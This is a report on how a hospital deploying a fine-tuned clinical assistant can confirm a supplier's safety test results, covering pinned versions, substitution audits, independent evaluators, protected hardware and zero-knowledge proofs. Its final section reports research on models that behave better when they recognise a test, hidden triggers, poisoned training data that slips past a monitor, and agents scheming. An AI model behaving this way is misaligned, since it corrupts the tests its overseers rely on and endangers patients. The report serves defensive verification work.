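Suppose a change completely alters the answers to one request in 100,000 and leaves the rest the same. Then *ε* is 0.00001, and 200 requests raise the chance of detection by no more than 0.2 percentage points. If the test includes no requests that the change affects, *ε* is zero and more requests of the same kind don't help detect it.

Few suppliers would plant a hidden trigger, and these experiments used small models and artificial tasks. But an ordinary update can also have effects limited to rare cases. If the hospital's vendor changed only how its software reads scanned letters, a test on typed records would give the same results as before.

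### Model names that change their meaning

When a supplier hosts the model, the deployer can't compute a hash of it, and the model name the deployer calls may not always refer to the same model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) investigated whether public information is enough to link a hosted model to its published safety results. It scored nine companies that serve their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and seven hosts, including AWS Bedrock, Together AI and Replicate. The scorecard has 29 questions on topics such as version names, notices of changes and safety reports, and four more for hosts.

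One person scored the companies using public documents, terms of service and ordinary use of the APIs, and recorded more than 270 pieces of evidence. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores. When no company met a criterion, the researchers searched for counterexamples before recording a zero.

| What the company does | Companies, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Gives its models versioned or dated names | 9 |
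| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Documents a name that customers can fix to one version | 5 |
| Publishes which version each general name currently points to | 2 |
| Names the exact version it tested, in a form customers can call | 1, in part |
| Lets an outsider confirm that the served model is the tested one | 0 |

Suppliers test their models, but their reports don't always identify which version produced the scores. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives detailed safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but customers call dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the report doesn't identify which of these produced the scores. Only Anthropic partly closes this gap. It reported that it had tested the final released version of Claude Opus 4.7, which customers can call by a fixed name. However, some of its dangerous-capability scores are the highest across several internal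 versions, including some without safeguards, so not all of those scores describe the released model.

DeepSeek's customers could call "deepseek-chat" without interruption from May 2024, while the model behind that name changed through ten documented releases over nineteen months. DeepSeek announced these changes, but a deployer that tested "deepseek-chat" once and kept calling it would have ended up using a model it had never tested. Google and Anthropic also offer names that move to newer versions. A deployer should always call a fixed version and should expect the model behind any name containing "latest" to change.

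A deployer can't tell exactly what a host runs from a model's name, even if the name is fixed. Only Together AI, of the seven hosts, published the numerical precision of its models. Microsoft's Azure service applies a default content filter that OpenAI's own API doesn't have, so the same OpenAI model can behave differently on the two services.

Replicate, a commercial hosting company, has the strongest system in the sample. It labels each version with a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available, so an evaluator can record the label and call the same version months later. Customers still have to trust Replicate to run the version on the label, because they can't compute the hash themselves. Sharif has proposed that services also sign a record linking every output to a model version and configuration, in a draft that has not been adopted as an internet standard. The record would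 provide evidence in a later dispute, but customers would still have to trust the service to record the version truthfully. Secure hardware can reduce the need for that trust.

Abraham and Bucknall studied large developers and hosts, not companies that fine-tune other people's models, and scored only public information. A small supplier may have weaker records than OpenAI, but if it tuned an open-weight model, it has the files and can give a customer their hashes, the manifest and a fixed version name without publishing anything.

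### Comparing a hosted model's answers with a reference

A deployer can also test a hosted model statistically, by checking whether its answers could have come from the model the supplier claims to serve. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) compares two samples of answers, one from the service and one from a trusted copy of the model. If the samples differ by more than chance would explain, the service is probably running a different model or running the same model differently. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used this method on three unofficial resellers of well-known models. At one of them, the answers sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed detectably from the official models' answers on mathematics and science questions. According to the study, passing such a test doesn't certify a service, because the test covers only the questions in the sample.

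Detection is harder when a service substitutes another model for only some answers. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test designed for this case. The test ranks one answer per prompt from the service among many from a trusted copy of the model. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. The prompts should look like normal traffic, because a dishonest service could otherwise recognise a test and send it to the right model.

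Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, give the most detailed error rates. Their method needs a copy of the claimed model's weights, which it uses to calculate how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. For an answer made up of words or word fragments *t* = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the score is

*z* = Σ(*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √(Σ*σ*ₜ²),

where *s*ₜ is the surprise of each piece of text, *H*ₜ is the surprise the model would expect at that point, and *σ*ₜ² is the variance. Answers that the claimed model wrote seldom score above 3.

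Honest hosts use different temperatures and other settings, which can make all their answers look slightly odd. The method therefore first finds the temperature at which the scores centre on zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. It raises an alarm if the count exceeds a threshold, which the team set by running the claimed model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. The thresholds ranged from 5 to 8 out of 200 answers.

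The team tried the method on 26 honest services running one of two open-weight models, with 200 requests per audit. The false-alarm rate was below 1% for 23 of them and 6.9% for the worst. At 6.9%, a deployer that ran an audit every month would have about a 58% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, assuming the results were independent of each other. Each audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor.

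The next table shows how often the method raised an alarm when a service that claimed to run Qwen3.8-27B used another model for 10% of its answers. Short answers had at most 30 pieces of text and long ones up to 400.

| Model that wrote 10% of the answers | Detected, short answers | Detected, long answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
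| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a relative with a different design | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, on another company's service | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, on its developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |

With 400 requests, detection of the previous release on the other company's service rose to 62% for short answers and 93% for long ones. Long answers from the same release still went undetected on its developer's platform. When Mei and colleagues adapted the two older methods to allow for the same range of settings an honest supplier might use, neither detected a 10% replacement with 200 requests. They were comparing these methods with their own, and only on short answers, but the result suggests that passing one of the older tests is weak evidence against partial replacement.

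These figures are discouraging for fine-tuned products. The most similar model the team tried was a previous release, and two neighbouring checkpoints from the same fine-tuning run are probably even more alike. A silent update would change every answer instead of one in ten, which gives a test more evidence. But Mei and colleagues never replaced more than a quarter of the answers, and their temperature adjustment could mask part of a small change that affects all of them.

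An alarm also doesn't prove that the model was swapped. One honest service that openly added its own system prompt set off the alarm in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. A deployer would still want to know about the added prompt, because it can invalidate the old test results. The method is a poor check on precision, since services that ran the models at 4-bit precision passed almost every audit with short answers.

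### What the hospital can do

The hospital's vendor has the model's files, so it can hash them even though the hospital can't. The hospital should ask for a signed manifest from the day of the test, a fixed version name, and a record of that name with every draft. An outside evaluator with temporary access to the weights could run a test like API-TAIL without giving the hospital a copy.

The hospital can also build its own reference if its contract allows the testing. On the day it accepts the product, it sends a few hundred invented patient records, asks for several drafts of each and keeps them all. Some of the records should contain planted faults, like those in its pre-purchase tests. Every month it sends the same records again, mixed in with normal work, and compares the new drafts with the old ones. The hospital doesn't need access to the weights to do this. If the vendor has committed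 to one configuration, the comparison doesn't have to allow for the wide range of settings that weakened the older tests, so it should be more sensitive. If the drafts change, the hospital can ask for a new manifest and see which component's hash is different.

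## How can the results be confirmed when the supplier keeps the model secret?

The hospital can detect changes in its assistant by comparing drafts each month, but this doesn't show whether the vendor's original figures were true. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) lists three things that the user of a secret model needs to confirm: that the supplier ran this model on the test, that the model reached the stated level, and that the same model is in use later.

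A deployer without the weights can try to confirm the results in four ways. In order of effort, it can repeat some of the tests itself, bring in an independent evaluator, have the test run inside protected hardware, or ask for a mathematical proof of the score.

### Repeating the supplier's tests

The deployer can check a random sample of the supplier's results by sending the same prompts to the product and grading the replies in the same way. This requires the test protocol and the result for each prompt, but not the model's weights. If the supplier had falsified 5% of its results, a random sample of 60 would include at least one false result about 95% of the time.

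One mismatch proves little, because the same model can refuse a request on one try and comply on the next. The deployer should therefore send each mismatched prompt several more times. If the supplier recorded a refusal but the model complies ten times in a row, chance is a poor explanation, since a model that refused half the time would comply throughout only about one in 1,000 such runs. More likely causes are a different checkpoint, different settings or a mistake in the supplier's records, and the supplier should be able to find out which.

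The deployer should also add private prompts from its own work, such as old cases, complaints and near misses. These are usually more informative than the repeated ones, because the supplier can't have tuned the model to them. But on a hosted service the supplier can read every prompt, so these prompts may no longer be private after their first use. The deployer can hold back half of them until the first update and mix the other half with normal work, so that they are harder to recognise as a test.

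Repetition shows how the service behaved for one customer on these prompts. The deployer must still trust the supplier to serve everyone the same model and to keep serving it. The main expense is staff time for writing the prompts and grading the replies. The deployer also needs access before it buys and may have to negotiate for it. South and colleagues note that many high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, have no public API.

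### Bringing in an independent evaluator

An outside evaluator can examine things that a supplier won't show its customers. The evaluator signs a confidentiality agreement, tests the model and reports the results to the deployer. What it can find out depends on the access the supplier gives it.

| Access | What the evaluator can do | What this can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Send prompts and adapt them to the replies | Failures that appear in the answers, if the evaluator thinks to look for them |
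| Fine-tuning | Train a copy of the model a little further and test it again | Safeguards that a small amount of training removes |
| Weights and internal activity | Compute the hashes, switch off filters, and measure or change activations | Whether this is the tested file, and whether its good behaviour comes from the model or from a filter around it |
| Documents and staff | Read training records and discarded results, and interview the engineers | Faults in the training data, and the other checkpoints and tests that the supplier tried |

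An evaluator with only query access brings skill and some independence, but is no better than a customer at identifying the model. Pogorelec (2026) notes in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that such an evaluator can't confirm that it tested the model customers receive. An evaluator with the weights can compute their hash itself and include it in the report.

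Evaluators can also use internal access to explain a failure. Guo and colleagues did this when they found that fine-tuned models still contained knowledge of what is dangerous. Fine-tuning access matters most to a deployer that plans to retrain the model, because evaluators can use it to find out how easily the safeguards break.

Evaluators can learn things from a supplier's documents and staff that they can't learn from tests. For example, if a supplier trained five checkpoints and published results only for the best one, an evaluator can find that in the training log but not in the model's answers. For most fine-tuned products, an evaluator with query access and the supplier's records would probably learn more than one with the weights and no records.

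The evaluator can test the model on the supplier's machines and take away only the results, so the supplier doesn't have to hand over its weights. The evaluator then relies on the supplier to load the right model, unless the evaluator computes the model's hash itself. A supplier that fine-tuned another laboratory's closed model can let the evaluator query the model, read documents and talk to staff, but only that laboratory could grant access to the weights.

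#### Who pays the evaluator

The supplier often pays for the evaluation, which gives it influence even without fraud. It can choose an evaluator known for lenient reports, limit the evaluator's time or access, or withhold a bad result and hire someone else. The evaluator may want another contract. Credit-rating agencies face the same conflict when the companies that issue bonds pay for the ratings. Staufer and colleagues found that evaluation reports seldom disclose enough for readers to judge the problem.

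Deployers can reduce the evaluator's conflict of interest even if the supplier pays. The deployer should choose or at least approve the evaluator. The supplier should pay a fixed fee whatever the result, and the evaluator should send its report to both parties at the same time. Several customers of one supplier could also share the cost of an evaluation, which would give the supplier less control over it.

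The confidentiality agreement also needs limits, because otherwise the deployer might never learn of a bad result. It can reasonably cover the weights, the training records and working attacks, but it should let the evaluator tell the deployer the scores, the kinds of failure it found, what access it asked for and didn't get, and whether the supplier stopped the work early.

The deployer must trust the evaluator to be competent and honest. The evaluation mostly requires specialists' time. A narrow test might take days, and a review of weights, records and staff could take weeks.

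### Running the test in protected hardware

The supplier wants to hide its weights from the evaluator, and the evaluator wants to hide its prompts from the supplier. Both can do so by running the test in a trusted execution environment, a hardware-protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that the machine's operator can't read or alter what runs inside. The environment can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which software it loaded.

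*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes three checks that an outsider makes on an attestation. The signature must trace back to the chip's manufacturer. The hash of the loaded software must match a version that the outsider already trusts. The attestation must contain a random number that the outsider has just sent, so that nobody can reuse an old attestation.

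#### The Attestable Audits protocol

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, turn this hardware into a procedure for safety testing:

1. The evaluator settles the test code and the prompts, in agreement with a regulator if one is involved.
2. A trusted execution environment starts from a public software image, creates a new encryption key and attests to both. The supplier and the evaluator each check the attestation, so they know which software will be able to read what they send.
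3. The supplier uploads its encrypted model, and the evaluator uploads its encrypted code and prompts.
4. The environment decrypts everything, computes the hashes and runs the test in a sandbox, an isolated area that stops the model or the test code from tampering with the rest.
5. The test code produces one overall score. The environment signs an attestation that ties this score to the hashes of the model, the code and the prompts, and publishes it in a public log.
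6. When the product goes into service, another trusted environment loads the model and stops if its hash differs from the one in the log. Each reply then comes with a signed record that links the model, its score, the prompt and the reply.

The last step makes it possible to check that a hosted model is the one that produced the test results, which ordinary hosting doesn't allow. If a supplier skips this step and uses protected hardware only for the test, the supplier proves that some model earned the score, but not that customers receive that model.

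The protocol lets the supplier have the environment make a compressed copy of its model, test the copy, and then serve the full version. An attestation shows that the copy came from the full model, but not that the two behave alike, so the deployer should insist on a test of the version it will use.

The published score also leaves out the individual replies. This protects the supplier, but it means the deployer can't tell whether a judge model has misgraded them. To help catch such errors, the evaluator can write test code that also releases a random sample of replies, or that has two judges grade each reply and reports how often they disagreed.

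#### What it costs

The prototype used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and ran without a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs language models. Schnabl and colleagues tested it with a compressed Llama-3.1-8B on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. They paid $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (words or word fragments) in the enclave, $2.61 on an ordinary CPU and $0.12 on a GPU. The enclave therefore cost 2.2 times as much as the CPU and about 48 times as much as the GPU. They report the second ratio as 21.7, but that figure compares the ordinary CPU with the GPU.

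Even at that ratio, a test that generates 1,000 replies of 300 tokens would cost only about $17 and take 45 hours in the enclave. On the GPU, it would cost 36 cents and take 25 minutes. A more serious drawback was that memory limits forced the team to compress the model. The compressed version scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the full-precision version on the GPU.

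Newer hardware removes most of these problems. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran models with protection on and off on the same machine, which had eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs and an Intel processor. Protection slowed well-configured systems by about 1% to 3%. A model with 229 billion weights, spread over four GPUs, slowed by about 1.5%. Slowdowns of 30% to 40% came mostly from avoidable software settings, so a supplier that quotes such a figure may have configured its system badly. On the older H100 chip, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports a fairly stable slowdown, although the larger of its two models reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests.

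The computation required is therefore no longer a serious obstacle. The supplier still has to set the system up, and someone has to review the software image. But the supplier doesn't have to start from nothing. According to Bicakci, Microsoft's Azure already runs a model service in protected hardware, with a public policy on which models, software and system prompts the service accepts.

*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) extends the idea to agents, using an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100. Before an agent starts a task, the system lists the tools and computer operations that the task requires. It blocks anything else and signs a record of every action, which several regulators can check independently without seeing the weights. The attestations add less than 1% to the running time. Such a record would give a deployer good evidence that an agent stayed within its permissions. The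 system also uses a language model to judge whether actions comply with regulations, so the signed record may contain the model's mistakes.

#### Whom the deployer must trust

The deployer has to trust the makers of the chips instead of the supplier's account of the test. In the prototype, Amazon both made the chips and owned the machines. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the test on several makers' hardware, so that each party can choose which attestation to believe. This makes the score more credible but increases the risk of a leak, because a flaw in any one of the systems could expose the weights.

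Researchers have found ways to attack trusted execution environments, and physical access is a particular concern. Duddu and colleagues exclude attacks by someone who can handle the machine, and Asad and Grunseid measured speed but did not test security. A supplier that tests its model on servers in its own building has physical access to them, and these designs may not withstand an attack by someone with that access. It is better to run the test on servers owned by a cloud company with no stake in the result.

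### Proving a score without showing the model

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) traces the use of these proofs in machine learning back to 2017. For a language model, the statement is that the model with a particular hash produces a particular answer to a particular prompt. The hash, prompt and answer are public, and the weights stay secret.

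To make the proof, the supplier's software rewrites the model's arithmetic as a very long list of equations. A full record of the calculation, with every intermediate number, satisfies them all. If the answer is false, no record that starts from the committed weights can do so. The checking program tests random combinations of the equations without reading the record, which would expose a false answer with near certainty.

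South and colleagues first demonstrated this for evaluation results on many kinds of model. The supplier proves that each test answer came from the model's weights and bundles the proofs with a hash of those weights. Anyone can then check the answers and calculate the score. Later, a customer who doubts an answer from the live service can challenge the supplier to prove that it came from the same weights. This doesn't have to slow the service down, because the supplier can answer customers immediately and produce the proofs afterwards. Random challenges would also make it risky for the supplier to serve a different model.

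#### How large a model can be

The largest language model in South and colleagues' study had only 250,000 weights, and proving one token took 2,781 seconds. zkLLM, another system from 2024, could handle a model with 7 billion weights. By November 2026, researchers had proved answers from a model with 400 billion weights.

| System | Model | Reported proving time | Keeps the weights secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
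| South and colleagues, 2024 | nanoGPT, 250,000 weights | 2,781 seconds for one token | Yes, but reveals the general design |
| zkLLM, 2024 | Llama-2, 7 billion | 388 seconds for one inference | Yes |
| FlashProve, 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion, about 17 billion of them active for each token | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches | Yes |
| Sable, 2026 | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |

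The times come from different machines and cover different statements, so they are more useful for showing the trend than for ranking the systems. The zkLLM figure is a later measurement from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system suited to models whose weights are already public. Its proofs leak a little information about the weights, and about 20,000 proofs would reveal them entirely.

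FlashProve is the most relevant system for a secret model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes it as a way for a provider to commit to a model and then prove that this model produced each response. Pogorelec reports that the commitment takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. Proving takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally.

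That overhead would be impractical for a busy service, but a supplier needs to prove a test's results only once for each checkpoint. For 1,000 multiple-choice questions of 1,024 tokens each, FlashProve would need about 2.6 hours on one H100 GPU. At the speed South and colleagues reported for their far smaller model, 1,000 one-token answers would take 32 days on one machine. The deployer would need to download about 19 gigabytes of proofs and spend nearly five hours checking them.

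These results make some recent assessments outdated. In April 2026, Bicakci considered such proofs computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of weights. In September, *Beyond Training* (2026) rated the technique "Requires R&D" and found that none of the four vendors it examined offered it. Deployers still cannot order it as a product, and the FlashProve team tested it on a model with public weights.

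#### What the proof covers

A zero-knowledge proof usually covers an integer version of the model, not the version that suppliers normally run. A proof requires a calculation with exactly one correct answer, but ordinary inference rounds numbers differently depending on the hardware and the number of simultaneous users. Researchers therefore rewrite the model with whole numbers, which changes its behaviour slightly. Solberg notes that on two sets of text, FlashProve's integer version chose a different next token from the 16-bit model at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions.

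If the supplier proves a score for the integer version but serves the ordinary one, the score may not hold for the model the deployer uses, as with compressed copies. One solution is to serve the integer version instead. Solberg's serving program for Sable's version generated text as fast as a common 8-bit version for one user, and 79% as fast for 32 users.

In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) proposes leaving the ordinary model in place and proving a random sample of its calculations within a rounding tolerance. The default settings are too loose for an alignment test because a supplier could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and always pass, and the replaced tokens could be the harmful ones. Lowering that limit to 10% multiplies the proving work by about 6.6. The full private proof has run only on small models so far, and took 450 seconds of GPU time for one with 0.6 billion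 weights.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a spot check that takes milliseconds, compared with minutes for zkLLM, but each proof reveals some of the model's weights.

Long answers are harder to prove than multiple-choice ones. By default, a FlashProve proof covers one token, the model's most probable next one. FlashProve can also check every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard, and it doesn't check random sampling. A shortened reply still passes, so a supplier could cut off an answer in an alignment test just before it turned harmful. Sable covers the whole reply, including where it stops, but doesn't protect the weights.

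Someone must also grade the replies, and the simplest arrangement is for the supplier to hand them over with their proofs and let the deployer do it. The deployer gains more from reading the replies than from seeing only a score. South and colleagues explain that a supplier can instead hide the replies and prove only the final score, but this requires a further proof that the scoring was correct. If a language model does the grading, the supplier would have to prove that model's calculations as well.

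With this method the deployer has to trust the cryptography and the software that checks the proofs, but not the supplier, an evaluator or a chip maker. The FlashProve team proved the protocol's main properties with Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments. People still have to confirm that the Lean statements, the paper and the running code all describe the same system.

### Fixing the model before the test

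A supplier that sees the test prompts in advance can train its model on them. To rule this out, it can commit to a checkpoint first:

1. The supplier freezes the product and sends the evaluator the hash of the weights and of every other component, such as the system prompt and filters. An outside service records the time.
2. The evaluator sends back a hash of its prompts, computed with some random characters added so that nobody can identify the prompts by guessing.
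3. The evaluator reveals the prompts or loads them into a trusted execution environment.
4. The supplier produces the replies, with evidence that they came from the committed model.
5. On delivery, the deployer checks that the product still has the committed hash.

If the supplier trained the model after seeing the prompts, the model would no longer match its hash. The evaluator's hash of the prompts protects the supplier, because the evaluator can't switch to harder prompts after seeing the first results. It also allows a fair comparison between suppliers, because the evaluator can give all their models the same secret test.

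When the supplier hosts the model, the hash alone doesn't show which model answered the prompts. The supplier could commit to one model, train another on the revealed prompts, and use the second to answer them. The fourth step therefore needs an attestation, a zero-knowledge proof, or an evaluator who loads the committed files.

A supplier could also commit to 20 checkpoints and later mention only the one that did best. To expose this, the outside service should number the commitments and show how many the supplier made for each product. A commitment doesn't help if the prompts leaked before the supplier made it. Once the evaluator has revealed the prompts, they are of little use for testing the next checkpoint, so the evaluator will need new ones. It can reuse prompts that stayed encrypted in a trusted execution environment.

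Committing is easy because it takes only a hash and a timestamp. But a supplier that tuned a closed model can commit only to the model's name and job number, so the deployer has to rely on the laboratory not to change the model they refer to.

### Choosing a method

| Method | What a good result shows | Whom or what the deployer must trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated and private tests | The service behaved this way for this customer | The supplier, to keep serving the same model | Staff time |
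| Independent evaluator | With the weights, that this file gave these results; with records, how the supplier chose them | The evaluator, whoever pays it | Days or weeks of specialists' time |
| Trusted execution environment | A model with this hash got this score on this test | The chip makers, the test software and the physical security of the machine | Setting up the system; about 1% to 3% of speed on recent GPUs |
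| Zero-knowledge proof | An integer model with this commitment gave these answers | The cryptography and the checking software | 72 to 94 times the usual GPU time with FlashProve; expert engineering |

For a low-risk use, the deployer can repeat a few dozen of the supplier's tests and add a few dozen prompts of its own. This catches careless reporting and wrong settings, which are probably more common than deliberate deception.

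A medium-risk use calls for larger private tests and a commitment from the supplier before the tests begin. If the supplier's staff produced all the results, an independent evaluator should repeat the most important tests. Query access is often enough for this, provided the evaluator can also see the supplier's full list of checkpoints and tests.

For a high-risk use, an evaluator approved by the deployer should examine the committed weights and the training records. If the supplier hosts the model, the deployer should also ask for the test and the daily service to run in trusted execution environments, because an evaluator can't tell from a visit which model the supplier will serve the following month. The deployer shouldn't require a zero-knowledge proof yet. The technique makes most sense when the parties trust neither each other nor any chip maker, and short answers are enough to settle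 the question.

The hospital's purchase is high-risk, and its vendor is well placed to meet these requests. The vendor has the weights and already rents cloud servers, so it could move the assistant to protected GPUs without buying hardware. It would first commit to a checkpoint. The hospital's clinicians would then load their faulty records in encrypted form, and the test code would release every draft for them to check for invented doses themselves. The vendor would never see the records, so the hospital could reuse them after the next update.

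## What can a confirmed good result still miss?

Suppose the hospital has confirmed that its vendor's test was sound, the scores are correct, and the tested checkpoint is the one drafting its discharge summaries. The assistant can still fail on the wards. Doctors may use it in conditions the test didn't include, the model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested, or its training data may have taught it behaviour that appears only in certain circumstances.

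### The system around the model

Two products can run the same model and differ greatly in safety. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, give the example of two clinical tools. One passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model and shows the doctor its first answer. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. A test of the model alone can't tell these tools apart. They write a product's behaviour as

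*B* = *f*(*M*, *S*, *C*),

where *M* is the model's weights, *S* is everything built around them (the system prompt, memory, document search, tools and screen design), and *C* is the setting, including the users, the task and the supervision. An evaluation with one *S* and one *C* is weak evidence about any other combination.

They also audited eleven well-known benchmarks, ten that test models' behaviour and one that tests judge models. Two coders from outside the team read each benchmark's paper and documentation and scored it on eight properties of interaction. These included whether the benchmark rewards a model for asking about missing information, remembering what the user said earlier, and helping the user check its answer. A property scored 0 if the benchmark did not cover it, 1 if it covered it partly or incidentally, and 2 if it measured it explicitly. The coders had to support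 every score above 0 with a quotation. They agreed on 92% of the 88 scores, and their Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, was 0.85 out of 1.

None of the original 11 benchmarks or the five the team added later scored whether an output helps the user check it, for example by citing a source or pointing out uncertainty. Only one of the 16 earned even partial credit for testing whether users can steer how the model works.

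Four of the benchmarks test some form of interaction, but each covers a different part of it. CURATe tests whether a model remembers safety-critical facts about the user, and Rifts tests whether it asks for clarification when it should. τ-bench tests whether an agent follows a company's policies over several messages. Common Ground tests how well a model and a user repair misunderstandings. A good score on one is weak evidence of how a model would do on the others. WildBench draws on more than a million real conversations but grades only single replies, so a benchmark's source material can also mislead readers about what it tests.

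The eight properties come mostly from research on how people use computers, and Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that a different list would have produced a different audit. They also looked only at public benchmarks, so a supplier's private tests may cover more. The finding still matters to the hospital because its main safeguard is the doctor who signs each draft. A draft that links every dose to a line in the patient's record is much easier to check than a fluent paragraph without links, but the vendor's 98% refusal rate would be the same whichever kind of draft the model wrote.

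Adding a safety feature around the model doesn't always help. The same team tried four designs with three models and had coders score 180 transcripts. Instructions to help users check the answers raised Claude Opus 4.7's average score for doing so from 0.42 to 2, the maximum. GPT-4o stayed at 0.33 under all four designs. With 15 transcripts for each combination, the experiment could have missed a small effect, but the difference between these two models is large. A supplier that reuses a system prompt that worked on another model should test it with the newly tuned one.

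Small changes can also make behaviour worse. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of new research, summarises experiments in which models in realistic settings almost never schemed (pursued a hidden aim against their instructions), but adding one snippet to the prompt or changing one tool could raise the rate dramatically. Anthropic reports that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did, so a test of one agent may miss problems that appear when a deployer runs several together.

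Long conversations also change the conditions, because the model processes each new message together with everything before it, while most benchmark prompts start a new conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which the whole conversation reveals that a user intends harm, although no single message does. Other tests let an attacker adapt to the model's replies and try again, and the model passes only if it avoids unsafe help every time. This standard is demanding, since an attacker with an independent 1% chance of success on each attempt would succeed at least once in 100 attempts about 63% of the time.

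### Models that recognise a test

A good test result may not predict how a model behaves in use if the model can tell when it is being tested. Training rewards good behaviour in situations that someone grades, so a model could learn to behave well only when grading seems likely. Invented company names or an overly convenient chance to misbehave can reveal that a situation is a test.

In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tracks cases in which the model's written reasoning considers how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored. OpenAI treats these cases as more serious when the model then acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access to the model, saw signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast, a trade publication. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour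 in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence" either way, according to Transformer, an AI news site. OpenAI later added a warning to the card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. In its November card for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI reported more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

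If a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, only the prompts it didn't recognise count as evidence about ordinary use. The table shows how much this can weaken a perfect score on 300 independent prompts, using the same 5% standard as before.

| Share of prompts the model recognised | Prompts that still count | Failure rate in use that the result can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 1% |
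| 41% | 177 | 1.7% |
| 90% | 30 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 3 | 63% |

This is the worst case, since a model can recognise a test and still behave as it always does. At Apollo's figure of 41%, the loss of evidence would be modest. But that figure includes only the awareness Apollo could see. Transformer points out that Astra writes down less of its thinking than earlier models, so the true share may be higher.

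Much less is known about fine-tuned models. They probably keep much of their base model's ability to recognise tests, but a small open-weight model may be worse at this than Astra. The closest evidence, on a related problem, comes from *Conditional misalignment* (2026), which examines three common remedies for emergent misalignment, including mixing in harmless data and training further on good behaviour. After any of the three, a model could pass standard tests but still misbehave when certain cues were present, and those cues were hard to predict.

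A model with this fault can pass a test without recognising it as one, because the test may not contain the cue. This is a problem for fine-tuned products because anything that resembles the training material can be a cue, and a product's daily work usually resembles it closely. The hospital's assistant was trained on discharge records and will process thousands more. If training left such a fault, the hospital's faulty records would be more likely to expose it than a public test about malware.

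### What the training data can hide

Developers often screen training data for harmful content, but data that passes can still misalign a model. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, using a small research model and a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. The test deliberately favoured the AI system that wrote the data, which could practise against the monitor, and Anthropic also has other defences. The result shows that such data can exist, but not how often a supplier would encounter it.

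Mixing in clean data doesn't necessarily remove the effect of bad data, and may even strengthen it. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned data with little effect by itself could teach a model a hidden behaviour when mixed with similar clean data. Unrelated clean data usually had a weaker effect or none. They worked mainly with two small open-weight models and purpose-built data, and haven't tested full fine-tuning of larger models. But the finding undermines the common reassurance that a combination of datasets is safe because the supplier checked each one separately.

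Training data can carry a hidden effect that nobody planted. Anthropic's research on "subliminal learning" found that a model can pick up misalignment from a misaligned model's reasoning even when that reasoning looks fine. A supplier that uses another model to write its training examples could unknowingly pass on a fault this way.

A data summary that shows no problems therefore can't replace behavioural tests. If a monitor that reads every example can miss a problem, a deployer can't expect to find it in a one-page description of sources and cleaning steps. Tests of the finished model measure the combined effect of all its training, including combinations that nobody thought to check, but only on the kinds of input the tests contain.

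### Trials in the deployer's own setting

A trial on real work addresses the problem of context directly and makes a test harder to recognise. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes even elaborate automated evaluations as only proxies for misalignment in the real world. But evaluations can be made more realistic. The April issue of *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) reports on a test environment that closely copied a real coding tool. Models did little better than chance at telling its records from real ones from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Any remaining clues came from the tasks. The hospital can avoid most of those clues too by sending ordinary records through its usual software.

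It could begin with a month-long shadow trial. The assistant drafts a summary for every patient who goes home, but the doctors still write their own and nobody sends the assistant's version. Clinicians then compare a random sample of the drafts with the records.

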